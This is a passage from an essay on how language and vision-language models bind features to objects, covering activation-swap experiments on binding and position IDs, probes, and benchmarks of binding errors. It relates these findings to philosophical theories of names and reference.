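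Replacing the country has a different effect. Feng and Steinhardt also replaced the activation for France with the whole activation for the first country in another text, such as Italy. The new activation had the same index but different content. The model then gave the new country's capital for Alice and still gave Bangkok for Bob. This is misattribution, since the model describes the right person incorrectly.

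Clark's examples of the two kinds of sensory error, such as neon colour spreading, were hard to classify. In the language model, the experimenters can identify the kind of error from which part of the sum they changed, rather than from how the error looks.

A name needs more than separable errors, as the example of the camera that measures hue and brightness showed. It should also let later stages collect information about one subject and use it. A harder version of the task tested this on a version of the model with 65 billion weights. The text said that Elizabeth lived in the capital of France, and the question added that the person living in Paris liked tan, along with similar facts about other cities. The model had to name Elizabeth's favourite colour. Its accuracy for the two people was 0.73 and 0.79 without any edit, fell to between 0.24 and 0.28 after either swap alone, and recovered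 to 0.71 and 0.77 after both. The wrong pairing created by a single swap therefore carried through a further step of reasoning.

Models don't always use indices. Feng and Steinhardt studied a multiple-choice task where a model had to remember that, say, A stood for "positive" and C for "negative". They found that the activations at the end of an option's text contained the letter itself. When they replaced these activations with ones from a prompt with the letters reversed, the model's answers almost completely reversed, even though the option's text was the same in both prompts. The model had linked each letter directly to its option, without using an index.

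### Indices that work in other tasks

If an index carries no information about what it marks, it should work equally well for people, fruit and shapes. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on texts about three people and three countries, replacing the differences between the indices with differences estimated from other tasks. Accuracy was 0.88 with the task's own indices and 0.31 with random vectors, compared with 0.33 for guessing.

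Indices from sentences that listed all the people before all the countries, with "respectively" at the end, gave 0.87. Indices from a task about favourite foods gave 0.80, and those from a task about coloured shapes gave 0.71, even though colours took the place of people in the latter. Biographies gave only 0.47, perhaps because each was about a sentence long and didn't fit into the activation of one word. The indices are therefore largely, though not completely, independent of what they mark, which makes them similar to the name "Feynman" on Kripke's account.

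### No alphabet of indices

Words like "first" and "second" are separate symbols, with nothing between them. To test whether the indices are also separate, Feng and Steinhardt removed the difference between two pairs' indices, which reduced the model's accuracy to chance. They then gave each pair a new index, made by mixing the ordinary ones in various proportions. Many of these mixtures worked, including some well outside the range of the originals. The model answered reliably when the two new indices were far apart, but its accuracy fell towards 50 per cent when they were close together.

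Smolensky's overlapping place vectors behave similarly. An index works by differing enough from the other indices in use, and it doesn't have to come from a fixed list.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a direction along which the index increases with the order of the items. In one example, they gave Llama 2 a text about seven boxes that contained, in order, coffee, a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and some meat. They then asked what was in the first box while moving its activation along this direction in equal steps. The answers were stone, map, map again instead of coat, string, watch and meat.

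Dai and colleagues explain that each item covers a range of values along the direction, so a step can stay within the same range or skip one. The model treats all values within a range alike, much as a reader recognizes different handwritten versions of the same letter. But the alphabet always has 26 letters, while the number of choices the model has depends on how many items are in the text. The sorting therefore seems to depend on those items rather than on a fixed set of index symbols.

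This direction tracks the order of the items, not their distance from the start of the text. Adding words such as "I see that" at the beginning shifted every later word, but the shift had almost no correlation with the value along the direction. Feng and Steinhardt had reached a similar conclusion by altering the position signals that attention uses. Moving the two people's activations past each other hardly affected the answers. Moving the countries' activations had a small effect, because the model slightly favoured whichever country was given the later position.

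### Which drink, before what drink

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model gets from an index to an answer. The model, Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, reads a story in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and is asked what one of them believes a container holds. It gives each drink an index for its order in the story. One copy of the index stays with the drink as an address, while another reaches the end of the question and serves as a pointer. Attention compares the pointer with the addresses and retrieves what is stored at the one that matches.

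Suppose a language model is asked about a story in which the first drink is beer and the second is coffee, and the correct answer is coffee. For another story, the correct answer is tea, the first drink in that story. Prakash and colleagues copied the activation at the end of the second story's question to the end of the first story's question. When they did this at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer". The copied activation meant something like "the first drink", and the model applied it to the drinks in the first story. After layer 56, the model answered "tea" instead, because by then the activation contained the drink itself.

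For nearly 20 layers, then, the activation picks something out without describing it. Unlike a proper name such as "Kyoto", the same pattern picks out tea in one story and beer in the other.

### Three ways to find Tim's tea

Most of this evidence came from texts with two or three items, which have at most one item in the middle. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups in nine models with 2 billion to 72 billion weights, and compared three ways a model might find an answer.

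In one of their examples, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In another list, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the activation at the end of the second question into the first, just before the model retrieved its answer. What the model then answered depended on what the activation contained:

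| What the activation contains | Answer in the first list |
|---|---|
| Positional: the second group | jam |
| Lexical: the group with Ann in it | ale |
| Reflexive: a pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

The models used all three. With 20 groups, position almost alone determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but explained only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups near the one the position indicated, so a middle position seems to mark an approximate place in the list, such as "around tenth", more than an exact one.

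Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built a formula that scores each item in the list. It adds a bell curve centred on the indicated position to two sharp peaks, one for the lexical mechanism and one for the reflexive one. For one of the smaller models, the formula's probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, where 1 means identical. Assuming that the model always used the exact position gave only 0.44. Treating every item as equally likely gave 0.50, which is higher because a vague prediction lowers the similarity less than a confident wrong one.

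The lexical mechanism is the most like using a name, since the word "Ann" itself leads to what the text says about Ann. But it only works in one direction, because a language model's attention reaches back to earlier text and not forward. The activation at "Tim" can't include information about tea that comes later, though the activation at "tea" can include information about Tim. The reflexive mechanism matters most for questions like "Who loves tea?", where the model has to find a pointer to "Tim" first and then follow it.

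Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the reflexive pointer is just the answer itself by changing the second list so that Ann loved cod, which was not in the first list. The model answered "cod" when they copied the activation one layer later than before, but not when they copied it at the original layer. At the earlier layer the activation must have held something that needed the word "cod" to be in the text. Clark wasn't sure that sensory names could be empty, but a pointer to a word that isn't in the text seems to be a clear case of an empty name.

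These findings limit what the 2023 swap shows. Exchanging two indices can completely reverse a model's answers about a text with Alice and Bob, but in a text about 20 people the index would often be vague, and the model would rely more on the words themselves.

### A grid of people and relations

A list that gives each person one favourite drink needs only one kind of index, but ordinary texts give several facts about the same person. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied passages in which, for example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. In Llama 3, they found that the activations for the four cities formed a grid-like pattern. One direction separated the cities by person and another by relation, with birthplaces apart from current homes. Berlin belonged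 in the cell for the second person and the second relation.

They tested whether the model used the grid by moving a city's activation across it and asking an analogy question, such as "Sean is to Perm as Jose is to what?" "Berlin" scored highest while the activation was in Berlin's cell. Its score fell smoothly as the activation moved away from the centre, until another answer scored higher. The borders between cells therefore mark where the top answer changes, while the activation changes gradually on both sides. Disturbing the activations within the grid reduced accuracy, whereas disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

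A grid like this separates the subject from the relation better than a single index does. The index for Jose can stay the same while the relation changes from birthplace to home, and the index for home can stay the same while the person changes. The relation's index encodes the order in which the relations appeared, but it also carries some meaning, as a predicate should. When Dai and colleagues wrote passages in which a person worked in two jobs and hated two others, the jobs with similar relations had similar activations within the grid.

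The grid also shifts with the subject matter. A grid fitted to texts about cities sometimes predicted the indices poorly in texts about other subjects. Correcting for the average difference between the two sets of activations improved the predictions, which suggests that the arrangement is similar but sits in a different place. All the passages were artificial, though a language model had made some of them read more naturally.

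### Names or position markers?

An index that tracks the order of items could just mark position, and then calling it a name would add nothing. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends this work to images, describes such ordering as a common finding in language models. Dai and colleagues' 2024 experiments offer some support for the view that the index only marks position, because the order indices of an apple and a box still matched closely when the text mentioned them near each other without saying that the apple was in the box.

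An order index can mark a position and still be a name, since all of Clark's sensory names mark positions. The character count that Gurnee and colleagues studied describes a line, whereas an order index helps the model retrieve what the text says about an item, which is much closer to what a name does.

It is less clear what the index picks out. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, used texts in which the order of people differs from the order of facts, such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third person but the subject of the second fact. The activation at the end of a question about Carol was closer to the usual pattern for a second fact than to the pattern for a third fact in 99.2 per cent of cases in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and in 96.2 per cent in versions of Gemma and Llama. At that stage the index seems to pick out a fact rather than a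 person, so Alice and Bob would share an index.

Zhou also averaged the change in activation when a question switched from the first fact to another, and added it to the activations for questions about new lists of four facts. Across changes between all the positions, Qwen gave the intended answer in 84.1 per cent of cases, Gemma in 53.9 per cent and Llama in 36.2 per cent. Random changes almost never produced that answer. The patterns for later facts were close together, like those for the middle positions in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' lists, and the first fact was the easiest to steer the models to.

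Early in training, models may represent people in a more name-like way. Zhou examined copies of OLMo 2 saved at many stages of training. After 5 billion tokens, switching a question from one person to another changed the activation in the same way regardless of the order of the facts. By 42 billion tokens, reversing the facts tended to reverse the change. The model had shifted from representing who the question was about to representing the position of the relevant fact, before it could answer reliably.

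### Variables and pronouns

An index seems closer to a variable than to a proper name, because a variable has no content of its own and can stand for different things on different occasions. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) reports that a transformer trained on simple programs learned to use its activations as addressable memory, in which it looks up a variable's value. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes attention heads that turn particular words into something like abstract variables. Given a pattern such as "cat dog cat", they represent that the first and third items are the same, whichever words fill those places.

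Variables, like names, are singular terms, so on this reading indices may still serve some of the functions of names. Once a text has assigned "x" to Alice, "x lives in Paris" is about Alice in particular. An index is like a restaurant table number, which stands for different customers every evening but for only one group at a time.

Unlike the variables of logic, though, indices can be too close together, and some are vaguer than others. Swapping x for y throughout a formula makes no difference, as long as neither is confused with another variable, but swapping the first index for the tenth could change a language model's output because the first is precise and the tenth is vague.

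Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, investigated when networks learn such indices. They trained small networks on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall", but with arbitrary symbols in place of the words. Swapping the indices reversed the answer in 100 per cent of cases, both in a transformer and in a simpler network without attention. The figure was 23 per cent with a vocabulary of only five symbols, and 44 per cent when every symbol had always appeared in the same role during training, either as a person or as a description.

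Li and Webb's networks didn't have to be systematic, but with varied training data they learned a method that worked for any combination. With less varied data, they could learn shortcuts instead. This bears on Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint that nothing forces a network to be systematic, but it doesn't show that human minds became systematic for the same reason.

The pointer at the end of a question resembles a pronoun, which also gets its reference from its surroundings. Like "the former", the pointer leads back to something earlier in the text. Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, studied how models choose pronouns in sentences such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at". They found attention heads that connect later mentions of a person to earlier ones, heads that pick out groups such as Mary and her sister, and heads that use this information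 to choose between "her" and "them". The models were less likely to use a plural pronoun for Mary and her bike than for two people.

This makes it possible to distinguish a pronoun from what it refers to. The index on "Alice" is present from her first appearance, whereas "he" depends on an earlier mention. The pointer functions as the pronoun and has to match the index that stays with Alice.

### Discourse referents

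In work from the 1970s and 1980s, the linguists Lauri Karttunen, Irene Heim and Hans Kamp described understanding a text as keeping track of "discourse referents", which are what pronouns refer back to within the text. These are like file cards. The words "a table" start a new card, and later sentences about the table add information to it. Kamp's notation for a text about a table made in Australia begins with a variable, x, and lists the conditions that x is a table and that x was made in Australia.

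This fits the binding IDs well. "Alice" and "France" carry matching indices, as if the text had said that item 1 has the name Alice and that item 1 lives in the capital of France. The word "Alice" is another description of the item, and the index is the common subject that Clark's argument about matte and red things requires. Dai and colleagues made the comparison with Kamp's theory in 2026. Their grid supports it because one person's index stays the same across several relations.

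A file card should also change when the text reports a change. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models texts in which objects go into boxes, move between them or come out, followed by a question about one box. They trained probes on the activation of CodeLlama, a model for programming, at the last word before the answer. Probes for whether an object was in the box asked about were right nearly 90 per cent of the time, against about 50 for guessing. Probes for which box each mentioned object was in were right less than 30 per cent of the time, against about 12 for guessing. The model collected the relevant statements when it reached the question, and didn't seem to keep an up-to-date record of all the boxes.

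Tang and colleagues also found that the model handles removal crudely. When the text says that someone took the jar out of Box 2, the model marks the jar in a way that makes "jar" a less likely answer about any box, not just Box 2.

This is good evidence against a running summary stored in a single activation. It is weaker evidence against discourse referents spread over many words, since Dai and colleagues found their cells in the activations of the cities, not at the end of the text. But Tang and colleagues also looked for updated records in the phrases that reported each change, and found none. Oh and Demberg (2026) report a more positive result in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. In Gemma and Llama models, they identified a small set of attention heads that carries information about changed pairings forward and uses the new pairing when the model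 is asked about the item. Both studies found that much of the computation happens when the model processes the question, but they differ on how well the model has prepared for it.

The indices are probably best read as discourse referents labelled with imprecise numbers, at least in short texts where nothing changes. But a discourse referent should remain the same individual when its role in the text changes. For example, a text might first mention Berlin as the place where Jose lives and later as a city whose mayor has resigned. Dai and colleagues' grid would give Berlin a cell under Jose in the first sentence, but they did not investigate what index it would get in the second.

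## Binding by place in vision models, 2024 to 2026

Language models use the order of items in a text to keep them apart. The items in a picture have no such order, but each has a place, and models that answer questions about images seem to use these places in much the way Clark proposed for the senses.

In most of these vision-language models, a vision transformer called the vision encoder turns the image into one vector per patch. A small network converts those vectors into a form a language model can process along with the words of the question. A red square may cover four patches, so the model has to join those patches to one another as well as "red" to "square".

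### First the place, then the colour

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, gave Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B images with unfinished captions. If an image shows a red square and a blue circle, and the caption reads "This is an image with a red square and a", the model should continue with "blue circle". At the last word of the caption, activations in the middle layers varied with the position of the unnamed object, and hardly at all with its appearance. A few layers later, they varied with its colour and shape instead.

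To test whether the model uses an object's place to find its colour, Assouel and colleagues copied the outputs of attention heads from one image's run into another's. Suppose the first image has a red square on the left and the missing circle on the right, and the second image has them the other way round. Copying the outputs of certain heads, mostly in layers 18 to 21, from the second run into the first made the model more likely to answer "red". The copied outputs worked like the words "the thing on the left", which in the first image is the square. If the second image instead had a green star where the circle should be, copying the outputs of heads in layers 21 to 27 made "green" more likely, because the model had already retrieved the colour by that stage.

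Assouel and colleagues call the vectors for places position IDs, and isolated them with the same kind of averaging used to isolate binding IDs in text. They took images with four objects in a two-by-two grid and calculated the average difference between the keys (the vectors that attention searches through) at two positions. They then added this difference to the keys of one object's patches and subtracted it from the keys of the other object's patches.

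When they did this in layers 21 to 28 and asked for the colour of one shape, the model gave the colour of the other object, with an efficacy of 93 to 99 per cent depending on the pair of positions. The same change in earlier layers had much less effect. The colours were intact, but the model retrieved one from the wrong place. This is another case of misreference, and the index that fails is a place, as in Clark's account.

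*Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, covers seven models and adds an earlier stage to the mechanism. When the caption mentions a red square, heads in about layers 12 to 16 find the square in the image and retrieve its position ID. Later heads use the IDs of the objects already mentioned to select the position of the object missing from the caption. The model then uses that position to retrieve the missing object's features.

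### When the index is weak

The model makes more mistakes when objects share features. Assouel and colleagues compared grids in which the objects had varied colours and shapes with grids that reused a few of each, so that a red square might appear with a red circle and a blue square. The position IDs were weaker in the repetitive grids. They then tried a repair. At layer 18, they replaced the activation at the end of the caption with the average activation for the same target position in the varied grids:

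| Grid | Varied features | Shared features | Shared features, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The repair recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so weak indices cause some of the errors. But the researchers had to know where the missing object was to choose the right average, so the repair in effect gave the model the object's location. The model still made about half of the extra errors, which suggests that something also goes wrong when it retrieves the features, unless the average was too crude a substitute.

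*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) examined where binding starts to fail, using a search task much like Treisman's. The task was to determine whether an image contained, for example, a green T among green Ls and red Ts. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the patterns for objects that shared a colour or a shape partly overlapped, as they would if the model built each pattern from a colour part and a shape part. The model's attention also went mainly to other objects that shared a feature with the target.

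This could easily weaken a position ID, because attention takes a weighted average. Suppose attention should retrieve the position of a red square in column 1 but gives 40 per cent of the weight to a red circle in column 3. If position varies evenly along a direction, the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, which is close to column 2, which may hold a third object. Two touches on an arm caused the same kind of error in the touch neurons.

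### "Left" as a description

Models can also be asked to report position itself. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as whether the dog is to the left or right of the cat. They placed pictures of objects at each position in a four-by-four grid and recorded the activation at the object's name in the question. Subtracting the average over all 16 positions left a vector for each position, which they call a spatial ID. In the middle layers, these vectors also formed a rough grid.

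They then changed the spatial ID at the object's name while 11 models answered questions about photographs. In the median model, this reversed which of the two answers was more likely for about 64 per cent of questions, compared with 29.5 per cent when they used random vectors of the same length. Moving an object's spatial ID between those of two other objects made the model more likely to answer that the object was between them.

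Here the word "dog" already picks out the subject, and the spatial ID encodes where the dog is, so the ID works as a predicate. In the caption task, a position code worked as a name because it picked out an object so that the model could find the object's colour. Gurnee and colleagues' character counts had already suggested that one kind of code could fill either role.

### Two sources of position

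*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* reports that the vision encoder supplies position information and that the language model also computes it. In the paper's simplest task, a model is shown three coloured squares in a row and has to name the colour of the one to the left or right of another.

Probes trained on the squares' patches, immediately after the vision encoder, identified almost perfectly which square was first, second or third. On the blank background, the same probes gave each square's answer in a strip around it. To test whether the strips mattered, the researchers exchanged the position information of the left and right squares while keeping the colours where they were. The model named the square on the wrong side when they changed both the squares' patches and the surrounding strips, but changing the squares' patches alone had no reliable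 effect.

The researchers could see the language model's own contribution only after removing the encoder's. They replaced each square's vectors with those from an image containing only a square of the same colour, in the middle, and replaced the background vectors with those from an empty image. Accuracy dropped substantially but stayed above the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Copying only the squares' patches, in about layers 11 to 20, now changed the answer. The language model had evidently built a second set of indices, mostly for relative position, and attached them to the objects.

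The researchers also used the probes to correct mistakes on photographs. They added the directions that the probes had learned to every patch of the image, without telling the model where the objects were:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors corrected | Errors corrected by random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 53% | 72% | 40.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 60% | 82% | 54.5% | 13.1% |

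These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers chose the strength of the edit separately for each question. But the gains persisted when they chose the strength on one set of questions and tested it on another. The edit lowered scores by at most five percentage points on seven tests unrelated to space.

It is less clear why the edit works. Directions learned from horizontal rows corrected 33 per cent of mistakes about above and below, compared with 35 per cent for directions learned from vertical columns. The researchers infer that the model uses a shared code for order along any axis. If so, the edit may strengthen the model's general use of position more than it makes the index for any particular place more precise.

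### Measuring binding in bits

All these experiments show that position matters to the answer, but not how much of the binding a network's activations contain. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define a measure of this. F is the list of features present in a scene, such as red and square. O is the list of objects present, where an object is a combination of features, such as a red square. Z is the representation, for instance a network's activations. The binding information in Z, beyond what the features alone reveal, is

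I(O; Z | F) = H(O | F) − H(O | Z, F)

H is uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The formula takes the uncertainty about the objects when only the features are known and subtracts the uncertainty that remains when the representation is also known.

Suppose there are two equally likely scenes. One contains a red square and a blue circle, and the other a red circle and a blue square. Both have the same features, so F doesn't help to tell them apart, and H(O | F) is 1 bit. If the representation is only a list of the features, the whole bit of uncertainty remains:

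1 − 1 = 0 bits of binding information

If the representation joins each colour to its shape, no uncertainty remains:

1 − 0 = 1 bit of binding information

A representation can also carry part of the binding information. If it always leaves the two scenes with odds of 90 to 10, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so it carries about 0.53 bits. A network can therefore have only about half of the binding information and still support fairly accurate guesses.

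This measure quantifies the problem Jackson raised for the adverbial theory, but it doesn't show how a network does the binding. A network with a separate detector for every combination of colour and shape would also score 1 bit, even though it would have nothing like a name.

Huang and colleagues applied the measure to DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer that Meta trained without labels. Each image contained 18 objects in six colours and six shapes. They trained probes to determine which objects were present, and estimated the remaining uncertainty from how well the probes did. Many vision transformers have a summary token, a single vector that represents the whole image, as well as a token for each patch. The two differed greatly:

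| Representation | Share of all information about the objects | Share beyond what the features reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Summary token | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patch tokens | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The summary token contained some binding, in a form similar to the one Smolensky proposed. A probe that could only add activations recovered 0.8 per cent of the information beyond the features, while one that could also multiply pairs of activations recovered 37.9 per cent. A simpler multiplying probe, which reused one "red" part for every red object and one "square" part for every square, did almost as well. The token therefore seems to represent many objects roughly as products of a colour and a shape.

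Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, found a still larger difference with another encoder, SigLIP. Their images contained one small target among 10 to 50 other objects, some of which shared its colour or shape. A probe had to identify the target's colour and shape in both the original image and an altered version. Probes that used a single vector for the whole image succeeded at most 3.5 per cent of the time, barely above the 2.8 per cent expected from guessing. A probe that learned to give some patches more weight before averaging them succeeded 93.5 per cent of the time, and one given the target's location succeeded 99.3 per cent of the time.

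Averaging explains much of the loss. If the target covers 4 of 400 patches, changing its colour changes the average by a hundredth as much as it changes those four patches, and all the other objects affect the average too. Selecting a place first avoids this, and Treisman thought attention did this selecting in people.

Vision-language models usually receive all the patch tokens, not just the summary. If their encoders resemble DINOv2 in this respect, nearly all of the binding information reaches the language model, and many of its errors must come from failing to use that information. Huang and colleagues' probes can't establish this by themselves, because they measure what can be decoded, not what a model uses.

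### Do the models name places or objects?

A position ID seems to support Clark over the philosophers who thought that vision attributes colours to objects. The strips of background seem to support him too, because there would be no reason for an object's index to extend over blank patches beside the object. But vision transformers also represent something more like objects.

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to tell whether two image patches belong to the same object. The probes were right 90.2 per cent of the time for DINOv2-Large, compared with 72.6 per cent for always answering "different". In one photograph, the probe separated overlapping deer and joined disconnected regions of the same deer. Accuracy was much lower (76.3 per cent) for a network trained to fill in hidden patches, so binding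 depends on the training and not on the architecture alone.

Li and colleagues treat each patch's activation as the sum of a feature part and a binding part, as Feng and Steinhardt did for words. Removing the binding part made the network worse at other tasks. If that part were a name for an object, it should be the same on all of the object's patches and different on every other object's, even if the objects look alike.

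Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, tested the probes' answers against this standard, and they fell well short. In DINOv3, a newer version of the same network, a probe gave patches of one large object a 74 per cent chance of belonging together when they were up to three patches apart, but only 50 per cent when they were 22 to 32 apart. Singal describes the decline with a simple curve:

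P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

Here d is the distance between the patches, λ determines how quickly the probability falls, and c is the level at which it flattens out. On one set of photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43.

Singal points out that some decline is unsurprising, since neighbouring patches tend to look alike. The part of the signal that doesn't depend on distance seems to reflect what kind of thing a patch belongs to. The probes were 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same kind, such as two chairs, than at separating objects of different kinds. Comparing the similarity of the patches' activations directly gave a difference of only 5 to 6 points. Over long distances, the signal is therefore closer to the predicate "is part of a chair" than to a name for one chair. The probes also grouped a handle with its mug as readily as they grouped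 two patches of the mug, so it is not obvious whether a name would pick out the handle or the mug.

Even so, the signal reflects more than closeness and similarity. Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, gave several vision transformers images of two identical blobs, so that a probe could not separate them by colour or shape. They then rotated or rearranged the patches to break up the outlines. The probes generally did worse on the broken outlines, though still far better than chance. Some attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, linked neighbouring patches more strongly when a line ran smoothly from one into the next. Switching off five of these heads often hurt the probes' performance more on whole blobs than on scrambled ones. A continuous outline is evidence that patches belong to a single object, not just to the same region of space.

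The most plausible reading is that these encoders group nearby patches into something like Clark's proto-objects, without giving each object a reliable name. Language models can then find the groups by position. Clark thought that vision names places first and proto-objects afterwards, but here the later stage still relies heavily on a code for places.

Still images can't show whether an index names a place or an object, because every object in them stays in one place. The human experiments that troubled Clark used discs that shared a place and crosses that moved. A similar test for models would track two identical balls through a video and swap their indices after the balls had crossed. The index would follow the ball if it named an object and stay at the same location if it named a place. Kang and colleagues found index-like vectors in video models, but these mark when something happens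 rather than which object it happens to.

### How often models still bind wrongly

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *InstaBind-Lite*, measured binding errors directly in August 2026. Their 524 images contain groups of three to six things of the same kind, such as cars or cups, and the questions ask, for instance, what colour the leftmost car is. A wrong answer counts as a binding error if it is true of another member of the group. Results for four of the seven models were:

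| Model | Correct answers | Binding errors, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5% | 9.3% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.1% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9% | 13.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4% | 34.0% |

Gemini gave answers that were true of nothing in the group (9.7 per cent) more often than it made binding errors, in which the answer belonged to a different object, so binding was no longer its main difficulty. The other six models made binding errors more often.

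In about 80 per cent of the binding errors, the answer came from an object next to the right one. Xu and colleagues see this as evidence that neighbours compete, but most of their groups have only three members. Picking a wrong object at random from a group of three gives a neighbour two times out of three, and across all their groups the figure is about 60 per cent. The excess over chance is therefore about 20 points, which still fits a code in which neighbouring places overlap, as in Smolensky's example with "here" and "there".

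Accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of binding. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, tested six small open models on questions with three possible answers. They scored 28 to 51 per cent on location and 31 to 45 per cent on counting, where guessing would give 33. They scored much higher on relations between wholes and parts, but still got 66 to 95 per cent on 500 of these questions when Chodavarapu replaced the pictures with plain grey, because a model can reject an answer like "the pants are wearing the man" without seeing the picture. Colour questions were a fairer test, since the picture raised the scores of three of the models by 18 to 39 points. Neither benchmark included the strongest models of late 2026, which may make fewer errors.

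One remedy is to make a model deal with objects one at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write down each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering, and another to answer immediately. Both learned to count up to ten objects. With 11 to 15, the copy that answered immediately scored 0 per cent, while the one that wrote coordinates still did well. Both struggled to count objects in real photographs.

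Written coordinates also stay distinct however many objects the model has listed, because "4.3" and "8.6" are strings of separate symbols, whereas the position-ID vectors for two neighbouring places can blend. In Molmo-7B, which its makers had already trained to point this way, attention settled on each object in turn as the model wrote that object's coordinates. When Haputhanthri and colleagues replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, the model tended to write the second object's coordinates.

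## What fixes the reference of a pattern in a trained network

When researchers swap the position codes of two objects in a vision model, the model gives the colour of the wrong object. The codes therefore work as names, but the swap doesn't show what they name. Each could refer to a place in the room that the camera faced, a region of the photograph, or only a cell in the grid of patches, and the model's answers would be the same in all three cases. Interventions inside a network mostly provide evidence about the role a pattern plays, rather than what it stands for.

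In Hilary Putnam's 1975 thought experiment, Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers, which looks and tastes like water, is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets wrote the same things about "water". Suppose that engineers on each planet later train a language model on those old texts in the same way, from the same starting weights. The two models will have identical weights, and any edit will have the same effect in both. But on Putnam's view, "water" refers to H2O on one planet and XYZ on the other. If a pattern in each model refers to the local liquid, no experiment on activations could reveal which liquid that is.

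### Three readings of "red"

Suppose researchers find a direction in a text-only model that is active for "red", and adding it at the words "the car" makes the model write that the car is red. The direction then works as a predicate. It might stand for the word "red", for the colour, or for whatever writers call red.

The first reading, that the direction stands for the English word "red", is the easiest to test. Such a direction should be active on "red tape" and inactive on the French "rouge" or "the colour of a ripe tomato". If it does the opposite, and adding it to the network's activations on French text produces "rouge", it doesn't stand for the English word. Interventions can narrow the choice of readings to that extent.

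The other two readings are harder to separate because writers mostly call red things red, so the readings give different results only where writers are wrong. Suppose nearly every text describes a rare brown beetle as red because an early naturalist misreported it, and the direction is active whenever the beetle comes up. The model has misrepresented the beetle if the direction stands for the colour, but not if it stands for what writers call red. The activations are the same either way, so the readings differ only over what counts as a mistake.

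### Causes and correlations

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how a computer's symbols could mean anything to the computer itself if, as in a dictionary, they only lead to more symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask the same about vectors in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). The simplest answer is that a pattern stands for whatever it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. A text-only model has no direct contact with tomatoes, but tomatoes affected the people who wrote its training texts. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such indirect links are enough, since most people can talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it.

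Correlation links a pattern to too many things to fix its reference. The "red" direction correlates with the colour of tomatoes, with what people wrote about them, with the word in the prompt and, most strongly, with the activations one layer earlier. Clark had the same problem with the thalamus. Correlation also doesn't allow for error. If the beetle regularly activates the direction, the direction carries information about things that are either red or that beetle, so its activity is never wrong. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, give the example of a row of dominoes. The fall of the second indicates that the first fell, and it knocks over the third, but we don't need to say that it represents anything. A causal theory can allow for error only by adding something, such as Clark's condition that all goes well.

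### Codes that only the experimenter can read

*Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (Brette, 2018) makes a broader objection, from neuroscience, to reading content off correlations. Brette argues that neural codes carry information only by reference to things whose meaning the experimenter already knows. For decades, researchers held that certain neurons in the brainstem encode the difference in loudness between the two ears. But those neurons are also sensitive to the difference in arrival time, the overall loudness and the mix of frequencies. An experimenter who keeps these other properties fixed can work out the loudness difference from the firing rate. The animal doesn't know what the experimenter kept fixed, so it can infer much less from the same firing rate.

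The objection applies to probes. To train a probe for red, researchers first label some examples as red and others as not red. The word "red" in their result comes from the labels.

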